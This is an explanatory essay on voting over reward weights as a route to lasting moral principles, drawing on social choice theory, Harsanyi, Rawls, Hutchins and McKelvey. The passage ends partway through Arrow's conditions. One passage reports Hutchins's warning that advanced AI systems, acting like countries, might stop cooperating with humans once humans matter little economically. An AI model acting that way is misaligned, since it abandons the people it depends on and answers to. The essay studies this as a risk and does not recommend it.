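# Voting on reward changes: can a population agree on lasting moral principles, and whose values would they be?

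## What it means to vote on reward changes

Voting on reward changes is a way for a group to choose its values. Each member of a population (people, computer programs, or a mixture) judges outcomes by a list of features it finds rewarding, each with its own weight. The population votes on changes to these weights, for instance on whether equality should count for more from now on and private gain for less. The procedure belongs to social choice theory, the mathematical study of how individual preferences combine into group decisions. It also draws on an older question in ethics, whether people can have preferences about their own preferences. The procedure is appealing because it can be repeated in many very different situations. If the same population votes in all of them and a few changes win every time, those changes may be principles that nearly everyone would endorse on reflection, or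 they may only reflect who voted and how the votes were counted.

In reinforcement learning, a branch of AI, a reward is a numerical score that a program learns to maximize by trial and error. Developers of language models fit such a score to many people's comparisons of answers. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) argue in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that this fitting is largely a problem of social choice, because one reward function has to serve people who disagree.

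### The weighted sum, and one vote

Take three features of an outcome: the agent's own gain ($f_1$), equality among the people it affects ($f_2$) and harm avoided ($f_3$), each scored between 0 and 1. The agent's reward is

$$R = w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + w_3 f_3$$

where the reward weights $w_1, w_2, w_3$ set how much each feature counts. Say a farmer upstream has to decide how much water to draw from a river. A heavy draw scores (0.8, 0.3, 0.2): good for the farmer, bad for the fields below. A light draw scores (0.5, 0.3, 0.8). With weights of (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) the heavy draw earns 0.58 and the light one 0.52, so the farmer draws heavily. With weights of (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) the figures are 0.52 and 0.55, and the farmer holds back. A tenth of the total weight has moved from own gain to harm avoidance, and the people downstream have water.

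A reward change is a proposal to replace the weights now in force with others, like the move just described. Only the ratios between weights matter, so it is convenient to make them add up to 1. Weights of 6, 2 and 2, for example, rank every pair of outcomes exactly as 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 do. *The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) studies a close relative of this model, in which every voter has an ideal list of weights and the group must settle on a single list. The paper stresses that the group will reuse the list it picks. A voter who loses on the weights may therefore keep losing every decision that those weights settle, rather than just one decision as in an ordinary election.

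Three agents now vote on whether to change the weights from (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) to (0.5, 0.2, 0.3). Each has its own ideal set of weights and prefers the option closer to that ideal.

| Agent | Ideal weights | Distance from old weights | Distance from new weights | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 0.14 | 0.24 | against |
| B | (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) | 0.65 | 0.57 | for |
| C | (0.3, 0.1, 0.6) | 0.51 | 0.37 | for |

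These are ordinary straight-line distances. A's weights differ from the old ones by 0, 0.1 and 0.1, and the root of the summed squares is 0.14. Measuring the angle between the lists instead, as Baharav and colleagues do, gives the same three votes. The change passes 2 to 1, with B and C in favor even though they don't agree on much else. B's vote is a little odd, because B cares most about equality and the proposal does nothing for it. B votes yes because own gain loses weight and harm avoidance gets exactly the 0.3 that B wanted for it. C votes yes because harm avoidance is C's main concern.

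The population then moves to another scenario, a situation with its own roles, resources and payoffs, and votes again. If a reward change, or a rule behind it such as "shift weight from gain to harm avoidance whenever gain has more than half", wins in every scenario of a stated range, it is a scenario-invariant principle and a candidate for what the population wants its own wants to be. The range must be stated because a rule that wins in a dozen disputes over water may well lose in a famine.

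But if A, B and C always vote by distance from fixed ideals, they will vote 2 to 1 over the river, in a shipwreck and in a hospital, because the scenario doesn't enter the calculation. Invariance then shows only that their ideals did not change. Repeating the vote tests something only if a change of scenario can change votes, either by changing what the voters stand to gain or by changing what they think is right.

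### Voting for gain and voting for what is right

In the river example, the agents might vote purely on how much water they expect to get. If A lives upstream and B and C live downstream, A votes against the change, B and C vote for it, and it passes 2 to 1, with the same agents on each side as before. If A and B live upstream and only C lives downstream, the change fails 2 to 1, although nobody's ideal weights have changed. These two votes measure only how many agents live on each stretch of the river.

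Economics long tended to treat these two kinds of vote as one, and the economist Amartya Sen made the classic complaint about this in *Rational Fools* (1977). He objected that a single preference ordering is supposed to reflect a person's interests, represent their welfare, sum up their idea of what should be done and describe their actual choices, all at once. His counterexample was commitment. *Rational Choice Theory, Commitment, and Toward a Rational Basis for Quitting Smoking*, a chapter that traces Sen's argument, explains commitment as choosing an act that one believes will leave one worse off than another available act. Commitment differs from sympathy because a sympathetic person takes other people's welfare into account, whereas commitment goes beyond considerations of welfare altogether. An agent that lives upstream and votes for the light draw out of commitment knows that its vote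 will reduce its own harvest.

The same chapter reports an objection to Sen's framing from the philosopher Daniel Hausman. He argues that economists do not commonly use "preference" to mean what a person expects to be better off with, and that they would do better to mean an all-things-considered ranking, which already includes both self-interest and duty. That seems sensible as terminology, but it makes ballots harder to interpret. An all-things-considered "yes" mixes the voter's interest in the harvest with their principles in unknown proportions, and counting the votes cannot separate the two. Whoever runs the vote has to separate them beforehand, for example by having the agents vote behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing which position they will occupy.

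A voter's view of what is right can have two parts. *Consistency between taste*, a social choice paper from the late 1990s, separates a person's self-interested tastes from two kinds of values: "end-values", which limit the collective rankings the person finds ethically acceptable, and "aggregation-values", which concern how the collective ranking should depend on everybody's tastes. C might believe both that harm avoidance should have a weight of 0.6 and that a bare majority should not impose weights on A, but C can only vote yes or no on the ballot.

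### Preferences about preferences

An agent guided only by its present reward has little reason to vote for changing it. The light draw is worse under the old weights, 0.52 against 0.58, so a farmer who consults only those weights will refuse any change that leads to it, though the farmer might still like other farmers to change. A, B and C therefore also have ideal weights, which are meta-preferences: preferences about which preferences, or reward weights, to have.

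The usual example of a second-order preference is a smoker who wants a cigarette but wishes not to want it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says such an addict may prefer not to prefer smoking, and cites Sen's 1977 paper and Harry Frankfurt's 1971 paper for accounts of second-order preferences. Frankfurt's own example was a drug addict. According to teaching notes from Pomona College, he contrasted the unwilling addict, who takes the drug but regards the force behind the act as alien, with a "wanton", who may have conflicting desires but has no preference about which one prevails. Sen's version is closer to the voting model. People can rank whole preference rankings by how much they would like to have them, as A, B and C do when they compare lists of weights.

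It is less clear how to infer a meta-preference from someone's behaviour. *Meta-Preferences Are Weird*, by Charlie Steiner, describes at least three things it can mean for a smoker to want to quit. The smoker might be willing to take a pill that removed the habit, might have the emotions and ways of talking that go with wanting to quit, or might, if given access to a powerful AI's code, edit it so that the AI did not count smoking among the smoker's real preferences. Someone could easily fit one description and not the others. Voting on a reward change is like voting on whether everyone takes the pill. If the vote passes, even people who only talked about quitting take it. This may also alter how they vote next time, since Steiner notes that an action that changes preferences will probably change meta-preferences too.

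Meta-preferences can also give moral concerns priority without anyone building it in by hand. *Moral as a preference label*, a post on the Alignment Forum, treats the priority of moral over selfish preferences as a meta-preference, in which people label some of their preferences "moral" and want those to prevail, to a degree that varies from person to person. In the three-feature model, this meta-preference corresponds to an ideal list with a low first number.

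Gary Watson argued against Frankfurt in 1975 that second-order desires are just more desires, with no special authority in an inner conflict. If he is right, a vote on reward weights is just another vote on what people want, and there is no special reason to think it shows what they want on reflection. Elijah Millgram, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports, doubts that a chosen preference would even work. He imagines a car salesman who makes himself like the useless extras on the cars so that he can sell better. The salesman loses the job, and when the dealer offers him a car with all the extras, he turns them down because he remembers how he came to like them. This hardly matters for an artificial agent whose weights an engineer can overwrite, since the new weights drive its behaviour whatever it remembers, but a human population that passes a reward change still has to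 keep to what it resolved.

### Stable, robust and correct results

Suppose the voting goes on until nothing changes any more. What has been found? People use "it converged" for three quite separate achievements.

A result is stable when the procedure would not change it again. *Reaching Consensus Under a Deadline* (2019) explains that research on iterative voting, where voters may revise their ballots over many rounds, usually assumes the process ends only when no voter can manipulate the outcome any further. The model in Airiau and Endriss's *Iterated Majority Voting* has the same form as a vote on reward changes. A group repeatedly decides whether to remain in the current state or switch to an alternative that one member proposes. Their examples are amendments to a bill and successive deals over resources.

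Even a stable result may not be the option one would expect to win. A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option in a one-to-one majority vote. Suppose A, B and C have three options: the old weights, the new weights, and equal weights of one third each. Equal weights beat each of the others 2 to 1, with A against both times, so they are the Condorcet winner. But if (0.2, 0.35, 0.45), which lies halfway between the ideals of B and C, is added to the options, it beats equal weights 2 to 1, and equal weights are no longer the Condorcet winner. Some sets of options have no Condorcet winner, because majorities prefer one option to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first (a majority cycle). Even when a unique Condorcet winner exists, repeated voting may end at a different option, as Airiau and Endriss note in their slides.

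A result is robust to something if it stays the same when that thing varies. If the agents vote by fixed ideals, the 2-to-1 vote for (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) is robust to the scenario. It is not robust to the electorate, meaning those whose votes count and the number of votes each has, because the change fails if a second agent with A's ideals replaces C. It is also not robust to the voting rule, because A alone can block the change under unanimity. The order of votes matters too, since the proposal that passed against (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) loses if the population has already adopted equal weights.

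A stable and robust result is not necessarily correct. If everybody in a population has A's ideals, it will adopt (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and unanimously reject every later proposal, under any sensible rule, in any order and in every scenario. Hardly any result could be more stable or more robust, but the vote doesn't settle whether one's own gain deserves six tenths of the weight. Experiments have also found stable results that fall short by a more modest standard than moral truth, the good of the group. In *Strategic Behavior, Fairness, and Social Optimality in Multi-Winner Elections under Uncertainty*, Bürgermeister, Dong and Lewicki (2026) trained artificial voters and found that under uncertainty they converged on simple cutoff strategies that were stable and fair, but often worse for the group as a whole than other outcomes.

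### Martin's coherent extrapolated framework

Sammy Martin's 2020 proposal for a "coherent extrapolated framework" comes closest to a published version of the whole procedure. The name alludes to coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI do what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, as far as they would then agree. Martin wanted something buildable with methods close to those available in 2020.

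First, a program learns a reward model for each person, an estimate of what that person finds rewarding, from what they do and what they approve of. These often differ. For example, people discount the future more heavily in their actions than in their stated views. Martin's idea was that such differences help distinguish biases from real preferences. But someone still has to supply assumptions about what counts as a bias, because behaviour alone isn't enough to determine which part of it is preference and which part is error.

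Each person's reward model then drives a proxy, an artificial agent built to vote as that person would. The proxies vote repeatedly, adjusting to one another, until there is an unambiguous winner. Martin knew from social choice theory that every single-round voting rule must lack some desirable property, and proposed that if voters are going to vote strategically anyway, the system should let them do so and see where their strategies settle. An earlier project on kidney exchange had asked people which patients should have priority and used a standard statistical model of paired comparisons to combine their answers. Martin thought that model was too simple for the complicated preferences that a modern reward model would represent.

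Martin also gave the main caveat, which is that the outcome might not be humanity's CEV. The procedure starts from the moral assumptions that everyone's preferences count equally and that they count in the way the chosen voting mechanism makes them count. Repeating the vote cannot remove these assumptions, since every round applies them again. Martin's proposal also differs from the model of A, B and C because the proxies vote on what to do, given preferences that the learning step has already fixed. They do not vote on changes to their own weights, and no step repeats the vote across different scenarios to find what always wins.

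Martin cited an experiment with very simple learning agents as evidence that repeated voting settles sensibly, but called it little more than a proof of concept. Liekah (2023), in *Multi-Agents Reinforcement Learning In Iterative Voting*, describes experiments of this kind. Between 3 and 15 agents vote on three, four or six yes-or-no questions at once, and a majority decides each question separately. This method can produce a bad result. Suppose three voters most want yes-yes-no, yes-no-yes and no-yes-yes. Every question gets two yeses, so all three pass, and in Liekah's example each voter likes that outcome least. A population that voted separately on raising each of three reward weights could have the same problem. The agents learn only from how much they liked the last winning outcome. In results averaged over 500 games, group satisfaction rose over 2,000 rounds in most settings, but it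 hardly rose for 15 agents whose reward dropped steeply below their favourite outcome. The agents did not represent real people, and the questions did not concern reward weights.

Nobody appears to have run Martin's full procedure since, with or without votes on reward changes. Existing systems implement parts of it. In "virtual democracy", as Baharav and colleagues describe it, a program learns a model of each individual, the models vote, and a voting rule combines the votes. This has the proxies and the ballot, but it doesn't separate bias from preference or include rounds of mutual adjustment. The Habermas machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues presented in 2024 to help groups find common ground, uses a model of each participant to rank 16 candidate statements, then picks one with a voting rule. Its proxies vote on the wording of a statement, and the participants' own weights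 stay the same.

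## The case that different agents would agree on the same principles

No one has fully tested the procedure, so the hope that it would find lasting principles rests mostly on argument. Agents that want very different things still need some of the same protections, and agents that don't know which position they will hold have a selfish reason to care about every position. Either fact could lead a mixed population to vote the same way across many scenarios.

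### Rules that suit agents with different goals

Groups with very different aims, such as a chess club and a fishing fleet, can still agree on some rules, such as a ban on burglary. DeLesley Hutchins (2024), in *Morality as Cooperation Part II*, builds a general argument on this kind of agreement. Hutchins assumes a group of selfish agents with different objectives, who can negotiate and who do better over time by cooperating than by preying on each other. Cooperation brings money, status, computing power and, most obviously, protection from harm, all of which help with almost any objective. Each agent also has a moral code, a set of prohibitions and obligations that limits its choices without dictating them. In Hutchins's example, one agent wants to turn the universe into paperclips and accepts no limits, another wants profit but only through consensual trade, and a third wants to preserve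 biodiversity by non-violent means.

The agents reach a common code in four steps. Each agent first judges single acts by how they affect it. A trader may welcome the killing of a competitor and regret the killing of a good customer. The trader then generalises that murder is bad for it overall, because killing disrupts the cooperation that trade depends on. A simple rule against murder is also easy to explain to others. Next, in a thought experiment that Hutchins takes from Kant, the agent considers whether letting everyone act this way in similar situations would help or hinder other agents in pursuing their objectives. Hutchins applies this to a doctor who kills one healthy patient and uses the organs to save five others. The single act saves a net four lives, but if doctors could do this routinely, people would be too frightened to seek treatment.

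Finally, the agents negotiate, because their priorities differ and their thought experiments are fallible. They needn't agree on the reasons for a rule, and their codes need only share a minimal common part. Some agents will accept rules they dislike for the sake of the benefits. Hutchins expects the outcome to include freedom to pursue private objectives, bans on harm and theft, honesty, and a duty to punish violators, since free riders would otherwise exploit everyone else. The code should eventually stop growing, because every extra prohibition also restricts the agents that adopt it. The paperclip maker makes as many paperclips as it can without interfering with the others.

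The thought experiment is the doubtful step. A selfish agent's favourite rule is that nobody may steal except itself, and its own interests give it no reason to drop the exception. Hutchins answers that other agents will more readily accept a code that benefits everyone, which works if the agent needs their acceptance. The argument also supports harm avoidance much better than equality. Nearly every agent has a reason to vote for harm avoidance, but many objectives can be achieved perfectly well in an unequal society. In *Morality as Cooperation Part III*, Hutchins does mention an apparent consensus that excessive income inequality destabilises a society, but this gives agents a reason to limit inequality without valuing equality itself.

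Hutchins's codes restrict acts, whereas a reward change alters what agents want, but the two can have the same effect. In the river example, a farmer prefers the light draw to the heavy one as soon as the weight on harm avoided exceeds half the weight on own gain. Any reward change that passes this threshold prevents heavy draws just as a rule would. Someone has to patrol the river to enforce the rule, because farmers under it still want the water, but farmers with the new weights hold back without enforcement.

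Hutchins also proposes testing codes in a simulated world, where the experimenter assigns each group of agents a code instead of letting them vote on one. The agents learn to do as well for themselves as the code allows, including by exploiting its loopholes, while an evolutionary algorithm favours the codes of the groups that do best. Hutchins judged in December 2024 that the language models of the time probably could not reason about codes or negotiate them, and that simulating this would be expensive anyway. The simulation would therefore find codes that make groups successful, but it would not show whether their members would have chosen them.

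### Voting without knowing one's position

Suppose a group has 60 strong agents and 40 weak ones. If nothing stops them, each strong agent gains 2 by taking from others, and each weak agent loses 5. A proposed reward change would put enough weight on avoiding harm to end the taking, so everyone would get 0. Agents that know their position and vote for their own gain would reject the change 60 to 40. This would leave the group with a net loss of 80, because the strong gain 120 in total and the weak lose 200. If Hutchins's simulation measured a group's success by the sum of these gains and losses, it would select the change that the vote rejects.

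Now suppose the agents vote before they find out who will be strong. Each has a 60 per cent chance of gaining 2 and a 40 per cent chance of losing 5, so taking is worth

$$0.6 \times 2 - 0.4 \times 5 = -0.8$$

to every one of them. The ban passes 100 to 0, although nobody has become any kinder.

The economist John Harsanyi developed this idea into a theory of moral judgement in papers of 1953 and 1955. William Vickrey had sketched it in 1945, as De Coninck and Van De Putte (2024), in *Original position arguments*, point out: a fair distribution of income is the one a person would choose with an equal chance of landing in anybody's shoes. Harsanyi's impartial observer knows what everyone wants and how everyone would fare, but not which of these people the observer will be. With $n$ people, each identity has a probability of $1/n$. If $u_i$ is the welfare of person $i$, the observer's expected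 welfare is

$$\frac{1}{n}(u_1 + u_2 + \dots + u_n)$$

which is the average welfare of the society. A rational observer who cares only about their own prospects will therefore rank societies by average welfare, as a utilitarian would.

This calculation requires a common scale, on which a unit gained by a strong agent counts the same as a unit lost by a weak one. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, accepts that the argument requires such comparisons, at least rough ones. The calculation also requires an observer who treats uncertainty about which person they will be the same as uncertainty about what will happen to that person. Suppose two equally sick people need the only dose of a medicine, and a doctor can give it to the first patient or toss a coin. Someone with an even chance of being either patient has a one-in-two chance of getting the medicine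 both ways, so Harsanyi's observer sees no difference, though many people would call the coin toss fairer. Grant, Kajii and colleagues show that requiring this indifference forces the observer to ignore both fairness and differences in people's attitudes to risk.

John Rawls made a similar device famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). In what he called the original position, the parties choose principles of justice for their society behind a veil of ignorance that hides more than Harsanyi's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* entry, the parties don't know their own class, race, gender, talents, religion or values, or their society's history and wealth. They do know general facts about economics and psychology, and that almost any plan of life requires what Rawls called primary goods: rights and liberties, powers and opportunities, income and wealth,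 and the social conditions for self-respect. They compare a list of traditional theories of justice in pairs until they all accept the one that remains.

The result of a vote on values depends heavily on how much the veil hides. If A, B and C from the river example forget only where they live, they still have different ideal weights and may still split 2 to 1. If they forget their ideals too, they can agree, but only on what would serve them whatever their ideals turn out to be. Some critics of Rawls object that nobody can choose principles without knowing their purposes in life. A common reply is that people with almost any purpose need personal security and an absence of chaos, which brings the argument back to the shared interests Hutchins starts from. A thin veil has a different drawback, because it accepts existing desires as they are. The encyclopedia's example is racial prejudice formed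 in a segregated society, which Harsanyi's observer would have to count along with every other preference.

Unanimity is also easy to reach behind a thick veil. Since all the parties have the same information and the same kinds of interest, one of them could reason for everybody, and critics have asked why Rawls needed an agreement at all. Rawls's defenders answer that the parties commit themselves to live by the result, so they must choose principles they could honestly keep. That gives the agreement a purpose, but the 100-to-0 vote is still one calculation made a hundred times. Agreement among a hundred people who knew who they were would be much better evidence of a shared principle.

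### Average welfare or the worst-off

Rawls and Harsanyi start from similar premises but reach very different conclusions. Rawls held that the parties have no basis for assigning probabilities to positions, and so should follow the maximin rule: choose the option whose worst outcome is the least bad. Maximin corresponds to his difference principle, which permits social and economic inequalities only if they work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. Maximin and Harsanyi's rule lead to the same verdict on some bans and opposite verdicts on others, depending on how much each weak agent loses.

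| Loss to each weak agent | Vote when positions are known | Average effect of taking | Harsanyi's voters | Maximin voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60 to 40 against the ban | −0.8 | all for the ban | all for the ban |
| 3 | 60 to 40 against the ban | 0 | indifferent | all for the ban |
| 2 | 60 to 40 against the ban | +0.4 | all against the ban | all for the ban |

Harsanyi's voters weigh the losses of the weak against the gains of the strong. Maximin voters look only at the worst position, so any loss there decides their vote. Voters who know their position produce the same result in every row, because a strong agent gains 2 whatever happens to the weak.

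Harsanyi thought maximin was an absurd rule to live by. Suppose someone in New York must choose between a dull, badly paid job there and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. Because the flight might crash, a person following maximin would have to take the dull job, however small the risk. In Harsanyi's moral example, a doctor has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. Under the difference principle, the cancer patient should get the drug because they are worse off, which Harsanyi considered plainly wrong.

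Rawls agreed that maximin is a bad general guide to decisions under uncertainty. He defended it for an unusual choice that meets three conditions: the parties have little or no basis for estimating probabilities, the safe option is good enough that they care little about getting more, and the alternatives could leave them with something intolerable. He later said that the first condition mattered least. The parties also choose once and can never renegotiate. On this view, a person who takes their religion seriously won't risk the freedom to practise it for a chance at a higher income. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls used the maximin argument mainly to defend basic liberties and fair opportunities, and relied on other arguments for the difference principle. Harsanyi's two examples are therefore strong objections to using maximin as an everyday rule, but weaker objections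 to guaranteeing basic rights.

Rawls's parties make a permanent choice, whereas a population that votes repeatedly on its reward weights may be able to undo a bad one. If it can, this favours Harsanyi's rule for most reward changes, but Rawls's rule for any change that could ruin some members or alter the voters so much that they would never vote to reverse it.

The veil alone can't settle the dispute between Rawls and Harsanyi. De Coninck and Van De Putte identify which rules for group choice an original-position argument could support. Roughly, these are the rules under which it doesn't matter which individual gets what, or in which circumstances. Average welfare and maximin can both pass this test, while a rule that favours particular people because of who they are fails it. They leave open which of the rules that pass is right. Experimenters have tried to find out which rule people do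 choose behind a veil, but Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed about which rule people should choose.

Still, Harsanyi believed that Rawls's theory and utilitarianism would have similar practical implications in most situations. The ban in the top row of the table wins under both rules. A reward change like this is a better candidate for a lasting principle than one whose support depends on a particular theory of rational choice.

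### How varied scenarios could replace the veil

Real voters usually know who they are. The procedure might address this by moving them through many scenarios, so that an agent who is strong in one is weak in the next. Whether this makes them at all impartial depends on when they vote and what they can foresee.

Suppose chance reassigns the roles in every scenario, always making sixty agents strong and forty weak. In each scenario, the agents learn their roles and then vote on a ban that applies only to that scenario. The strong reject it 60 to 40 every time, though which agents are strong changes. Without the ban, each agent loses 0.8 per scenario on average, or about 80 over a hundred scenarios. The rejection is as robust to the scenario as any result could be, yet every agent would be better off with the ban.

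The result reverses if the change lasts. An agent who is strong today gives up 2 by accepting a permanent ban, but saves an expected 0.8 in each later scenario. Over three more scenarios it saves 2.4, which is more than it gives up, so even today's strong agents have a selfish reason to vote yes. A lasting reward change can partly replace the veil, because voters who know their present role don't know their later ones. This is probably the best argument for the whole procedure, because it doesn't require voters to be kind or to imagine that they don't know their present role.

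But it does require that agents switch roles unpredictably. If strength comes from something an agent keeps across scenarios, such as better weapons or faster hardware, the same sixty agents will be strong in the desert, on the ship and in the hospital. They can foresee this, so they will vote down the ban every time. Changing the setting, however often, would not put any of them at risk.

### Agents that will never be vulnerable

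Scott Alexander's *Cooperation Un-Veiled* (2014) illustrates the objection with a king. Behind a veil of ignorance, the future king would agree that oppression is bad, but no such veil exists, and the actual king knows he is king and wants to keep oppressing people.

Alexander's model has a hundred men, numbered from weakest to strongest, each able to overpower any weaker man at no risk, and a god who enforces agreements on those who make them. The men meet in random pairs. A ban on taking, where the victim loses exactly what the taker gains, benefits the weaker fifty but not the stronger fifty. The 99th man is the taker in nearly every encounter, so he would agree only to ban acts that hurt the victim more than a hundred times as much as they help him, such as breaking someone's ribs to relieve a bad mood. The strong therefore seem willing to accept some rules, though only weak ones, but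 neither ban wins agreement once the men consider who else will sign. The 50th man realises that nobody stronger than him will sign the ban on taking, so signing would stop him from taking from weaker men without protecting him from anyone. He refuses, which gives the 49th man the same reason to refuse, and so on down to the second weakest. The ban on breaking ribs fails in the same way, starting from the 100th man, who never had any reason to sign it.

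A binding vote wouldn't unravel like this, because a reward change also applies to the agents who voted against it. But someone has to enforce the change. If the strongest agents can stop others from changing their weights, they can refuse the result just as they could refuse to sign a contract.

Rawls had an answer to the king, but he didn't predict that the king would give way. He imposed the veil because people who know they are strong use their "threat advantage" to extract better terms, which makes the bargain unfair. He answered the complaint that a hypothetical agreement can't bind anyone by saying that the original position creates no new obligations, but helps people who already regard each other as free and equal work out what that commits them to. This is a good reply for such people, but it gives little support to the hope that agents of every kind would converge, because a king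 who doesn't regard his subjects as equals has no such commitment to work out.

Following Hume, Rawls described the conditions in which questions of justice arise, including rough equality of abilities and vulnerability to the combined force of others. Hutchins makes a similar point in Part III. Three to five weaker animals attacking together can bring down the strongest male, and a person can gain control of other people's work only by social means, such as employment, persuasion or intimidation. A country, however, can conquer another and take its resources. Hutchins expects advanced AI systems to resemble countries, with computing power in place of armies.

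Defenders of the hopeful view can reply that the strong usually have to deal with the same agents again. A strong agent that gains 2 by robbing a neighbour, but then loses trade worth 1 in each of the next five rounds, ends up 3 worse off. Alexander notes that if both sides know the number of rounds, neither has a reason to behave well in the last one, hence none in the one before, and so on back to the start. In practice, people rarely know which dealing will be the last. The bigger limitation is that the weak must have something to withhold. Hutchins points to North Korea and Tokugawa Japan as states that survived with little foreign trade, and warns that AI systems might stop cooperating with humans if the human share of the economy became small enough.

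Uncertainty about future power can give even a strong agent a selfish reason to back a ban on taking. A strong agent with a probability $q$ of being weak next time expects $2(1-q) - 5q$ from continued taking, which is negative once $q$ exceeds 2/7, or about 29 per cent. Few kings think they are that likely to fall. A much smaller risk is enough to justify a ban on gross cruelty. If an act harms the victim by 100 and benefits the perpetrator by 1, a ban is worthwhile for anyone with just over a 1 per cent risk of being the victim. Alexander suggests adding luck to the fights, so that a man's chance of winning is his strength divided by the two men's combined strength. With strengths of 1 to 100, even the strongest man then loses about 31 per cent of his fights against randomly chosen opponents, enough for him to back the ban on taking. But this depends on luck playing a large part, which a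 sufficiently dominant agent can prevent.

The weak can also join forces. Alexander observes that kings behave somewhat better because they know their subjects may overthrow them, and that some governments introduced welfare programmes to make revolt less attractive. But the strong can form coalitions too, and in the example they outnumber the weak. The forty weak agents could still get the ban by paying the strong to accept it. If each weak agent pays 3.6, it loses less than the 5 it would have lost without the ban, and each strong agent receives 2.4, more than the 2 it would get by taking. Everyone then votes for the ban knowing their own position, although the weak are paying protection money. In a negotiation like the one Hutchins describes, shared interests may stop the violence while the terms still depend on who could have done the most damage.

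None of these replies works against an agent that needs nothing from the others, expects to stay on top and could defeat all of them together. It might still vote for the ban out of commitment, in Sen's sense, knowing that it will be worse off. The ban would then pass because the agent already cared about the weak, without needing any argument from self-interest.

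## The case that the winner depends on the voting rule

The population may fail to settle on anything even if every agent, including the strongest, votes only on what it thinks is right. When there are three or more options, majorities can contradict one another, and the winner then depends on how someone organises the votes.

### A cycle among three agents

A, B and C have the same ideal weights as before and now choose among three lists of weights. The table shows how far each list is from each agent's ideal, and closer is better.

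| Option | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| X = (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) | 0.14 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Y = (0.1, 0.5, 0.4) | 0.62 | 0.14 | 0.49 |
| Z = (0.4, 0.1, 0.5) | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.14 |

Y beats X by 2 to 1, with the votes of B and C. Z beats Y by 2 to 1, with the votes of A and C. X beats Z by 2 to 1, with the votes of A and B. Each agent's ranking is consistent, but the group's majority preferences form a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

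Whoever sets the order of the votes can now pick the winner. If the first vote is between X and Y, Y wins but then loses to Z. If it is between Y and Z, Z wins but then loses to X. If it is between X and Z, X wins but then loses to Y. The option that enters last always wins, so a chair who shares A's ideals will save X for the last vote. The result matters by the river because farmers draw heavily with the weights in X and lightly with those in Y or Z.

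The cycle can also mislead anyone looking for scenario-invariant principles. If ideals are fixed and an organiser uses the same order of votes in the desert, on the ship and in the hospital, the same option will win all three times, and the organiser may mistake it for a lasting principle. A different order would have made a different option win all three times. Changing the scenario won't reveal this unless the organiser also changes the order.

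### One weight or several

The problem disappears if the population votes on a single weight. The ideal weights on own gain for A, B and C are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. C's ideal of 0.3 beats any higher weight because B and C prefer it, and any lower weight because A and C prefer it.

Duncan Black proved in 1948 that this works for any odd number of voters with single-peaked preferences. Each voter has a favourite point on a common line and likes options less the further they lie from it in either direction. The median voter's favourite, which has as many other voters' favourites on one side as on the other, then beats every alternative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) illustrates this with three bears sharing a pot of porridge. Papa likes it hot, Mama likes it cold and Baby likes it warm, so warm porridge wins. The bears disagree about which porridge is best, but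 their agreement that temperature is what matters is enough to produce a winner.

Three weights that add up to 1 leave two free to vary, so the ideals of A, B and C lie on a plane and form a triangle. There is usually no equivalent of the median voter in this case. Crès and Ünver (2005), in *Ideology and existence of 50%-majority equilibria in multidimensional spatial voting models*, trace this finding to Charles Plott, who showed in 1967 that majority voting on several dimensions typically has no stable outcome. The exceptions require the other voters to be paired off on exactly opposite sides of the winning point. With three agents, one ideal must lie exactly on the straight line between the other two, and even a slight shift off that line leaves no stable outcome.

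In *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (1976), Richard McKelvey showed that if voters judge options by distance, as A, B and C do, and no option beats all the others, a chain of majority votes can lead from any option to any other. The following chain starts from equal weights.

| Weights in force | A's distance | B's distance | C's distance | Votes for the move |
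|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 | |
| (0.2, 0.35, 0.45) | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.31 | B and C |
| (0.4, 0.1, 0.5) | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.14 | A and C |
| (0.4, 0.6, 0) | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.79 | A and B |

Every move passes 2 to 1, and every agent votes honestly for the option nearer its ideal. After three votes, harm avoidance has zero weight, and the result is further from all three agents' ideals than the starting point was. The farmers, who drew lightly under equal weights, now draw heavily. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, extended the result well beyond voting by distance. His version requires little more than that preferences are continuous and that no two voters' preferences coincide locally. An organiser can then generally design a series of two-way votes that ends almost anywhere, including at options that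 everybody likes less than some alternative.

However, the organiser has to close the voting at the right moment as well as control the order, because anyone who proposed a return to equal weights would win 3 to 0. The agents also have to be short-sighted, since C would have opposed the second move if it had seen the third coming. A population that stays free to make proposals probably wouldn't remain at (0.4, 0.6, 0) for long, but it wouldn't remain at equal weights either.

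It is harder to say how often real populations would cycle. People's views on different issues tend to be correlated, and Crès and Ünver cite research on the United States Congress in which two dimensions nearly always explain more than 80 per cent of the variation in votes. But Black's theorem applies only when there is one dimension. Discussion may help, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports evidence that deliberation sometimes brings preferences closer to being single-peaked. If A, B and C came to agree that the real question was how selfish to be, a median voter could settle it. They could also vote on one weight at a time, but the economist Xianwen Shi shows that the way a decision is divided into issues affects both the result and how well it serves the voters.

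### Arrow's theorem

Perhaps majority voting is simply the wrong way to combine rankings. Kenneth Arrow asked in 1951 whether any other method would do better, and began by listing what a good one should achieve. In their modern form, his conditions are these:

- Unrestricted domain: the method can handle any rankings the voters might have. With three voters and three options there are 2,197 combinations, counting ties.
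- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, the group does too.
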